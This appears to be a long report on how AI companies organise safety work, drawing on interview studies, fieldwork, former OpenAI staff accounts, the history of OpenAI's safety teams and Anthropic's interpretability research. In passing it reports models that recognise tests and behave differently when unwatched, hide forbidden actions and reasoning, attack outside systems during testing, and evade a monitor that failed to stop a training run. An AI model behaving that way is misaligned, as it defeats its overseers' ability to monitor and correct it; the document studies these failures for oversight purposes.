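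Metrics caused other problems. Many companies have North Star metrics, a few numbers such as revenue or monthly users that every team is supposed to improve. One doctoral student had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. Before the company would accept lower engagement from slowing its product down to reduce harm, his team had to show that leaving the product alone would lose more money. The company required no evidence to leave it alone. He never saw anyone find the evidence his team needed, partly because the company's data systems were not set up for the question.

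Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Some interviewees said that neither the law nor research was clear enough to support a firm demand, which makes this as much a scientific and philosophical problem as an organisational one. A Trust and Safety employee said that product teams often feared a loss of accuracy that did not occur in practice, so part of the resistance came from a mistaken belief.

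Reorganisations did the most damage to informal arrangements. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff seldom had the authority to order changes, so they depended on colleagues who trusted them, and each reorganisation could break up those relationships. If firms remember by doing, as Nelson and Winter argued, they are likely to forget how to do a job when the people who did it move to other teams. An automatic test in the training code would be more likely to survive a change of manager.

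Because the work depended on individuals, it was also risky for them. One employee who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected that he would have to expose a problem without any protection. Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced the greatest risk.

Ali and colleagues also heard from people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large technology company had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but these people had no reason to exaggerate the ethics teams' difficulties.

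The researchers told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, which slanted the interviews towards that topic. A study that asked which technical problems held up the work might have produced a different list. A few interviewees also described, and mostly liked, a more formal system in which every product had an impact assessment at the start and a committee reviewed the sensitive ones.

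### Developers who build on other companies' models

Most companies that use AI take a large pre-trained model from another developer and adapt it, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who do this and surveyed another 86, then compared the answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems.

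Awareness was high. For example, 97% of survey respondents considered it very or extremely important to check the content of fine-tuning data. Practice varied more. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing a model's safety, but only five described looking into the background of a pre-trained model, and only three described examining the data. Some tested thoroughly, combining automatic scores with human review, while others asked the model a few random questions and read the answers.

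Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little at the start of a project, when they choose a model and consider what could go wrong. Their survey cannot confirm this because, to keep it short, they asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out the early checks. The conclusion therefore depends on what 18 people happened to mention in interviews of about an hour.

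The survey asked how seriously respondents took eight other practices, on a scale from 1 (not doing it at all) to 4 (treating it as a critical task). Ensuring data quality came first, at 3.25, while documentation came next to last, at 2.93, and collecting users' feedback about safety came last, at 2.86. These differences are small, but when the same people rated the challenges they faced, poor documentation of other developers' models and datasets tied for first place with a shortage of staff. Documentation probably ranked near the bottom of their own practices because it mostly benefits whoever uses the model next, and the developer who writes it gets little in return.

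Respondents rated lack of time and money 4.00 out of 5 as a challenge, slightly below gaps in technical knowledge at 4.21. They agreed that nearly everything on the list was a challenge, so the ranking is weak evidence about which obstacle matters most.

The comparison with real incidents is more surprising. In the table, an incident can count under several concerns.

| Concern | Average importance to developers (out of 5) | Share of the 874 incidents |
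|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of pre-training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Storage and transfer of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers gave their highest importance scores to problems that account for few incidents in the database, and their lowest to a problem that appears in almost a third of them. They also put less effort into testing for misuse than into testing the model's behaviour. This mismatch is limited evidence that developers worry about the wrong things, because the database mainly records what the public can see. If a model produces racist output because of its training data, the database may classify the incident as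 biased output rather than as a data problem. The survey respondents also may not have built any of the systems in the database, and their eight importance scores are close together.

A formal routine can give new employees a rule to look up. One developer interviewed had to encrypt datasets before transferring them because company policy required it. A small team elsewhere also cared about its data, but relied on a spoken agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office.

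### People who make safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Building one takes expert work, and keeping it useful takes more, because the questions leak into training data and the relevant harms change. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom were then working in industry (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026).

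The participants from industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, records of real use, and feedback from users, and they constantly revised these internal tests. But of the five people who had published benchmarks, only one regularly updated his, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he released. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had intended to, but he never learned whether anyone was using his benchmark and lost motivation.

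Internal tests, like published benchmarks, have to define harm and keep up with changes in how people use a model, so scientific difficulty does not easily explain this difference. But internal tests also have a steady supply of new data and colleagues who need the results to make decisions. A published benchmark is more like the invented company's log test, which worked well enough but which nobody had the job of running. An equally good explanation is that benchmark developers saw little reward for maintenance. Access to data matters too. One participant, who worked on mental health, said that updating his benchmark would require new data that was hard to get.

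The same participant had organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get experts to agree on what counted as harmful. Another participant doubted that agreement was the right goal, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. If she is right, some safety work lacks a trusted measure because people disagree about safety, and a better scoring method will not remove that disagreement.

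Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews and recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so their findings do not show what is normal in the industry. The findings are a reason to ask more developers how they maintain their tests. They also suggest caution about benchmark scores that companies advertise. One participant thought companies often publish benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign, and a company's good score may have little connection with the tests it uses to make decisions.

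### How far to trust the reports

People who work on responsible AI are well placed to describe what gets in their way, but they are not neutral. Staff who handle accessibility, documentation or customer support might also say that their employer neglects their work. Researchers would have to ask those groups the same questions to find out whether companies treat safety work unusually badly. Participants interviewed by Ali and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind. They thought that privacy and security had more formal checks than AI ethics did.

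Surveys of ordinary developers may make companies look better than they are, because respondents want to appear competent and may overstate how often they test a model. Specialists' complaints may make companies look worse than they are. Researchers could check both against records, for example by asking staff to name the last five safety tasks they proposed and then looking up what happened to each one.

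Most people researchers approach also decline to be interviewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and interviewed 13. Nobody knows whether the people who declined had better or worse experiences than those who took part. Researchers keep employers anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many companies the 161 studies cover. Dozens of the studies may have interviewed staff at the same few large firms.

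The samples are mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Location probably affects the results. Privacy came first in the four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and the reviewers connect this with privacy law, which differs between countries.

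A bigger gap is that most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and few examine frontier developers. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over. Some probably do, because frontier developers also have release dates, and a tester who receives a model late has the same problem at any company. The start-up findings are less likely to apply to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

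Researchers who lack access to frontier developers often study what the companies publish. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 public safety documents from three generative AI companies and found that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. The documents are evidence of the companies' stated priorities, but researchers would need to interview staff to find out which priorities the companies act on. Such interviews are possible, since the participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included seven research scientists at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers asked them about the automation of AI research, but could have asked which safety tests their teams had dropped.

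Many of the researchers also have ties to the industry they study. Five of the nine people who wrote the 161-study review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published papers of the kind they were reviewing. One of the four researchers behind *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google Research, and those who ran the 2019 interviews came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies. Such ties can help researchers find willing interviewees, but they can also discourage criticism of an employer. They are unlikely to explain the review's central finding, because it reflects badly on the industry. About a fifth of the 161 papers have an author from industry, and a simple check would be whether those papers report low priority less often than the rest.

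## What ethnographers and departing staff have observed

Interviews can only recover what people remember and think worth mentioning. An engineer who spent an afternoon deciding how to cut documents into paragraphs is unlikely to bring it up when a researcher asks about ethics, because it did not feel like an ethical decision. Ethnographers, who spend weeks or months with a group, can record such decisions as they happen, along with the options the group dropped. But a researcher who spends half a year with one team learns little about other companies, and the team may work differently with a visitor present.

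### Field studies of AI teams

Samir Passi did six months of fieldwork with a data science team at an American company. In *Trust in Data Science* (2018), he and Steven Jackson described how the team and its business colleagues decided whether to trust a model. Besides checking accuracy scores, they asked whether the results fitted their experience of the business, whether the data were credible and whether anyone could understand the model. They reached agreement by negotiation as much as by calculation.

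In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Solon Barocas followed one of the company's projects from business goal to model. The company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and hoped to send the dealers better prospects. That goal was too vague for a program to act on, so the team chose something it could predict from its data: whether a person's credit score was above a cut-off. A fairness test on the finished model could check whether it predicted scores equally well for men and women, but not whether the team should have predicted something else. Passi and Barocas found that people rarely made such choices with ethics explicitly in mind.

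Similarly, a safety team that has to make a model "less deceptive" may count false statements, because software can check those, and miss true statements that mislead.

Yung-Hsuan Wu's *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) is a later study of a much smaller organisation. Wu observed the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation from October to December 2023. The organisation, which Wu calls the Foundation, supports small and developing states in diplomacy. Wu visited the lab in Belgrade twice, joined its online meetings, interviewed its staff and looked at parts of its code. The lab was building a system to transcribe conference sessions, summarise them and answer questions about them.

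A handful of people shaped the system's standard for a good summary. A linguist taught the lab to treat a session as questions and answers, and a debater taught it to divide answers into key points and supporting facts. The lead reporter had covered the same annual forum for years and wanted to know only what was new, so the lab began research on comparing sessions with earlier ones. By the reporter's standard, a summary might leave out a small country that asks for cheaper internet access every year, though Wu reports no such case.

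Before the lab could automate reporting, it also had to describe the work as a fixed series of steps. Human reporters sometimes emailed a panellist to clarify a remark, looked up background or asked a colleague. These checks were too irregular to fit the series, so the system left them out without anyone having to decide that checking with the speaker was unimportant.

### One engineering choice, step by step

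Wu describes one decision in enough detail to show how a technical choice can settle an ethical question. The lab's chatbot answered questions about the UN General Assembly from transcripts of countries' statements. Software cut the transcripts into chunks, such as paragraphs, and turned each chunk into numbers that represented its meaning. When a user asked what the United States had said about cybersecurity, the system found the chunks closest in meaning to the question, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

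The lab's manager saw a flaw in this. His example was a chunk saying that Donald Trump wants a wall on the southern border. If Trump was president at the time, the sentence probably states US policy, but otherwise it is one man's opinion. The chunk does not show whether he was president, so the chatbot could present a private opinion as a government's position, perhaps to a diplomat preparing a reply.

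The manager called this a performance problem, because the system was retrieving the wrong text. According to Wu, he never framed his concern in ethical terms. In December 2023 the lab began experimenting with other search methods and ways of preparing the transcripts. The chatbot also had a button that displayed the passages behind each answer, which Wu counts as an ethical safeguard because it lets users judge an answer for themselves. But the button also made the diplomat responsible for catching errors, and the displayed passage could lack the same context whose absence had caused the chatbot's error.

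Wu concludes that every design decision about an AI model is both technical and ethical. That may be true, but it does not help a company choose which of thousands of decisions to examine. In this episode, the retrieval flaw got attention because it looked like bad performance, which engineers already had a habit of fixing. The missing email to the panellist did not look like a fault, since the system was working as designed. This suggests the narrower but more useful conclusion that, if frontier developers behave similarly, a safety task is more likely to get done when its failure looks like a bug, though evidence from one small lab cannot establish this.

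### Ethnographic audit trails

Wu proposes documenting AI developers' practices as they work, in what the study calls ethnographic audit trails. Most ethical audits start from a list of principles and look at a model after its developers have finished it. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, hired an auditor who turned its principle of fairness into two statements and checked them against interviews and company documents. Such an audit can miss which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them. A trail would record this at the time, so auditors could use it later as evidence, and it might also reveal risks that nobody had listed.

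The proposal addresses a weakness of interviews, but it would take a lot of fieldwork. Three months at a small lab produced three episodes, and a frontier developer has thousands of employees. Observers also influence what they observe. Wu joined in the lab's research and, drawing on personal experience of a few conferences, wrote a script specifying what the summarising model should extract. Confidentiality was a problem even at a non-governmental organisation, where Wu could not publish copies of the technical material because most of it belonged to ongoing research.

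None of this fieldwork covered a safety team at a frontier developer. Former employees have described such companies, but their accounts are weaker evidence than ethnography because they were not taking systematic notes and they chose when to speak and what to leave out.

### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. On 3 October 2026, shortly after he resigned, *The Atlantic* published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to *The Indian Express*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches.

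Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and he argues that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. On this account, the release routine also leaves staff little time to change it, because they work in "perpetual sprints" from one launch to the next. Robinson could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were too busy with current projects to attempt much, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report.

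Robinson points to the Hugging Face breach, which some staff have blamed on release pressure, and to a later failure. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational but detailed Chinese summary of his essay, says that in the later failure a monitor raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and that someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson wants frontier developers to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He writes that he never knowingly met a colleague who had practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

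Robinson calls the problem one of culture, but he describes several problems that need different remedies. A slower schedule would give staff time to think, and engineers from aviation could design better layers of protection, but neither would supply the new science he asks for. The incidents show that controls failed, but not how much of the failure a slower schedule would have prevented.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Mint reports that it is also working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The company's recent actions partly support its reply. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, it had just cancelled a model's release because testing found safety problems,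 and it had stopped training its most advanced models. These decisions show that it doesn't always put the schedule first. But the pause in training followed serious incidents, and Robinson objects to this pattern of fixing problems after failures.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI explained its reasons for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 document that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. It thought developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with great caution, so it withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also believes that releasing these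 systems gives society time to adapt.

The argument has some force because users do things that testers don't foresee, and a company that tested only in private would have to guess at them. Robinson's comparison with aviation also supports his case less than it seems to, because aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes. According to Wallstreetcn, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does research at OpenAI, replied to the essay that aviation's lessons were painful but the industry moved slowly enough to learn them, and that AI does not have that much time.

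Learning from release works only if dangerous faults first appear in a milder form, the company repairs them before the next model makes them worse, and no single failure is too large to recover from. Robinson doubts that the last condition still holds. He quotes Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and sees a real risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

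Robinson argues that a model can do well in safety tests and behave differently in use, partly because it may recognise a test. This is a reason to study models in real use, as OpenAI does, but also to not release them.

The disagreement over release leaves out the dangers that arise during training and internal testing. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked another company during a test, and the model that set off the alarm was still in training. Postponing a public launch would not by itself have prevented either failure. Companies would need strong controls in place before training and internal testing begin, and iterative deployment barely addresses those stages.

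Other critics object to how OpenAI handles uncertainty. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company in 2025 of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He thought the document favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, argued in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that scientific uncertainty does not justify racing ahead until the uncertainty is gone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts part of this criticism. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says society will need powerful AI for defence, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

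A company could test whether its releases give useful warnings by listing its serious incidents and checking whether a milder version of each fault had appeared in an earlier release. If most had, the next question would be why staff had not acted on them. Otherwise, what the company learned from one model was doing little to protect people from faults in the next.

### French-Owen's account of working at OpenAI

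Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) gives a warmer picture of the company. He was an engineer there from May 2024 until the early summer of 2025 and helped launch Codex, its coding agent. He writes that many people at OpenAI work on safety, more than its online critics would lead readers to expect. He mostly saw work on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Some colleagues studied power-seeking AI, but he did not think it was the company's focus. Most of the safety work went unpublished, and he thought OpenAI should release more of it.

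Counting papers can understate how much safety work a company does, because it could have hundreds of people running classifiers and investigating abuse and publish almost nothing about it. But outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished work is good, so it is hard to give the company credit for it. French-Owen worked on a product, and the company restricted what staff could see, so his impression of the safety teams is partly second-hand.

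When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned that there was none, though the company later introduced one. He said researchers mostly worked on problems that interested them, and a problem that seemed "boring or 'solved'" would probably get no attention. Checking old graders for faults and keeping a test up to date are dull jobs, so they can go undone where researchers choose their own tasks, even if nobody is rushing. A slower schedule or a more cautious chief executive would not necessarily fix this.

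By contrast, OpenAI could move staff quickly for a launch. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT and had two the next day. The team built the product in seven weeks, often working until midnight and at weekends. French-Owen lists engineers, researchers, designers, a product manager and people who took the product to market, but no safety specialist. Others may well have reviewed the safety of Codex, which could use the internet. But since OpenAI could reassign people this quickly, a long staff shortage on a safety task would be at least partly a matter of priorities.

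The company's code would have made even a well-meant routine harder to carry out. Teams built their own tools, and French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as running agents, so a safety check added to one would not automatically cover the others. The automatic tests on the main code also broke more often than he expected. Engineers used to tests failing for trivial reasons may ignore a new one that fails for a serious reason. Rapid growth added to the difficulty. The workforce went from about 1,000 to 3,000 in a year, and most employees had been there for less time than he had.

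Robinson and French-Owen both describe a fast pace. French-Owen enjoyed it and was proud of what his team built, while Robinson thought it left too little room for care. They also wrote about different periods. The coding models French-Owen described in July 2025 could work for minutes but not yet hours, and their mistakes could do far less damage than those of the agents of 2026.

He also says that almost all of the company's communication ran through Slack, a messaging service, and that he received about ten emails while he worked there. The Slack messages would give an ethnographer a nearly ready-made audit trail. But they would not include what people said aloud, and staff might write more carefully if they knew an auditor would read them.

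### Who leaves and who speaks

Departing staff who criticize their employer attract more notice than those who leave contentedly, and most staff do not leave at all. In February 2026, the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in *The New York Times* that she had resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. In the same week, two co-founders of xAI posted friendly farewells, according to Tech Brew (2026). Friendly farewells contain little that researchers can use, and the same is true of some critical ones. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say why he was leaving.

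Departures are poor evidence on their own. French-Owen attributes about 70% of departures among OpenAI's leaders to the company's growth, which had made their jobs very different. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists OpenAI's heads of revenue, marketing and robotics among the prominent people who left in 2026. A researcher would need departure rates for every team to show that safety staff leave unusually often. Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 is more informative because he gave reasons that others could check.

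Current employees have reasons to be careful about what they say. In a 2023 thread, Joshua Achiam defended the safety record of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and disclosed that he worked for the company and had a financial stake in it. After leaving in 2026, he endorsed Robinson's main criticism and said that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. It is unclear from these two statements whether he changed his mind because the models had become more dangerous, as his explanation suggests, or felt freer to speak.

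Legal agreements can keep more from outsiders than loyalty does. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that some former staff had promised not to disparage the company, so their silence was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI released most of them from those promises in 2024, but confidentiality duties remain. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, the company dismissed three researchers for what Mint describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give current staff a reason to avoid journalists and academics.

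Some people claim that the public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign for regulation, which those accused deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but said that the decision to speak was entirely his. Less than a month earlier, he had been advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency at OpenAI, which suggests he wasn't following a long-standing plan. His motives matter less, though, than whether the company's records support his description of the release process.

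Journalists can reduce the bias by talking to many people, including those who stayed. An *Atlantic* article adapted from the book *Empire of AI* drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Altman seemed in 2023 to be trying to bypass safety processes to move faster. The board had also reportedly learned of a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases, and found that Altman had not been forthcoming about it. If this account is right, OpenAI already had a routine for the safety task, and the failure to follow it came from people who had the power to bypass it.

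## Safety teams: what they were promised and what they produced

OpenAI had promised Jan Leike's team a specific amount of computing power, so outsiders could check his reasons for leaving the company. OpenAI announced the team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023. It gave them four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that people could trust it, and have it do much of the remaining work. A separate group, Safety Systems, dealt with misuse of existing models, according to *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

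The pledge could be read in at least two ways. If OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023, the team might have expected to use 10,000 of them for four years. But the wording also fits one year's work by 10,000 chips spread over four years, or 2,500 chips at a time. Either way the amount was fixed, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary, blames growing investment and competition for making the pledge impossible to keep. Those pressures made every chip more valuable to the product teams, but they do not explain why a growing company could not provide a fixed amount.

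Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though it never got close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members across other research groups. Sutskever did not publicly attribute his departure to a dispute over safety, as Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) points out, though he soon founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Leike, however, wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken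 a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

The team still produced research in its ten months. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tackled the problem that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. It labelled the answers to a set of problems, mistakes included, and a much larger model trained on those labels. They then measured how much of the larger model's extra ability survived the poor teaching:

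share of gap recovered = (score with weak labels − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, and the large one scores 90 after training on correct labels and 80 after training on the small model's labels. The share is then 20/30, or two thirds. With an added training term that reinforced the large model's own confident answers, a model of GPT-2's level could train GPT-4 to about GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires. In June 2024, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI also published its work on extracting 16 million recognisable patterns from GPT-4's internal activity, with Leike and Sutskever among the co-authors.

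These were early results on a problem that nobody knew how to solve, and the full 20% might not have been enough to solve it by 2027. But the difficulty of the science cannot explain why leaders refused the team's requests for chips. Leaders' choices under competition explain the refusals better than routine does. Routine may have played some part, because the team apparently had to ask. If OpenAI had reserved the chips in the software that assigns computing jobs, product teams would have had to argue for taking them away. But the people who could have made that reservation were the ones who turned down the requests, and they knew about the pledge.

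### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, the company's safety lead, left in November. The head of its work on catastrophic risk stepped down in 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI also kept changing its safety teams.

| Team | Its job | What happened to it |
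|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission alignment | Promoting the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

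The table may make the record look worse than it was, because work can continue after a team is disbanded. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams. Arb Research, a research consultancy, listed OpenAI's safety teams in 2025 and found no named successor to Superalignment. Its list did include an alignment team, groups for interpretability, oversight and robustness, and a forthcoming team for misalignment research.

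The largest reorganisation came in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving, and OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A safety researcher in the same department as the people planning a training run may hear about it sooner. That could help, since Ali and colleagues found in their interviews that ethics staff had more influence when product teams consulted them early. The drawback is that one executive now has to weigh a faster model against a safer one, and an objection from the safety staff may never reach anyone more senior.

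OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on most of the facts about the Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes senior staff in existing teams taking over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the risks together. That would matter most for a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's ordering system to obtain a pathogen. The cybersecurity staff might test the break-in and the biology staff the pathogen, without anyone testing the two together.

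The routine tests continued after the reorganisation. About five weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, with results in all three subjects. Later in September it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Staff could therefore still stop a release under the new structure. The public record does not show whether the reorganisation ended work that was not yet routine, such as an unfinished test whose author moved to another team. Nelson and Winter's theory that firms remember by doing implies that such work would be the most likely to disappear.

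OpenAI's current safety staff have also put a good deal of their work into regular use. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI had published by early December 2026, describes counting signs of misalignment at successive steps of reinforcement learning and using the counts to decide whether to continue or change a run. It also compares test results with behaviour in real use. Models that often guessed what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although such guessing might be expected to make a model behave better in the test. The tests were still useful for ranking the models, because those with better scores tended to behave better in real use too.

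This is a substantial priority in practice, and it concerns the models that OpenAI has now. Superalignment was supposed to prepare for later models, but those may have arrived early. Kommersant reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI representative attributed the company's recent incidents to a lack of measures for detecting misalignment and to models that had advanced faster than expected. Several of the incidents depended on test environments that let a model reach the internet. Research on supervising superhuman systems would not have closed those connections, so the missing 20% might not have prevented these incidents.

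### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a plan to understand models fully by dividing them into meaningful components and tracing how these work together. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that researchers who could look inside a model might be able to block every jailbreak (a trick for getting around the model's restrictions) instead of discovering them one at a time. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

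The plan ran into trouble because single neurons, the small units that make up a model, seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers looked for meaning in combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, and neurons 1 and 3 for a chair, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains. Researchers used other AI systems to find these combinations, called features, and at first the results looked clear. But teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

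On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. People can learn less than before by reading what a model writes, because more of its thinking happens outside the chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team also expects its work to help Anthropic predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Finally, a complete account of a model had proved hard to get, while methods that turn a model's internal activity into text were making progress.

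One of these methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts from an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns those numbers into a written description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers:

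activation → description → reconstructed activation

Both copies train together, and they score better the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. A vague description leaves out information the reconstructor needs, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training. But the score does not directly reward truth, so a description could contain invented details and still help the reconstructor. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

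Anthropic used the autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the autoencoders than without them. Tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

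The invented company's locked-folder test became useful because an engineer attached it to a job that ran anyway, and Anthropic's audit may have done the same for this research. The audit had a set date and had to produce answers, and its readers could understand a plain-English description without years of studying features. The scientific advance was also necessary, since Anthropic was unlikely to use a method that did not work. The incidents also gave leaders a reason to want such tools. Superalignment had a much less useful product to offer its colleagues because it was working on models that did not yet exist. The two cases differ in too many ways to credit the outcome to Anthropic's routines alone.

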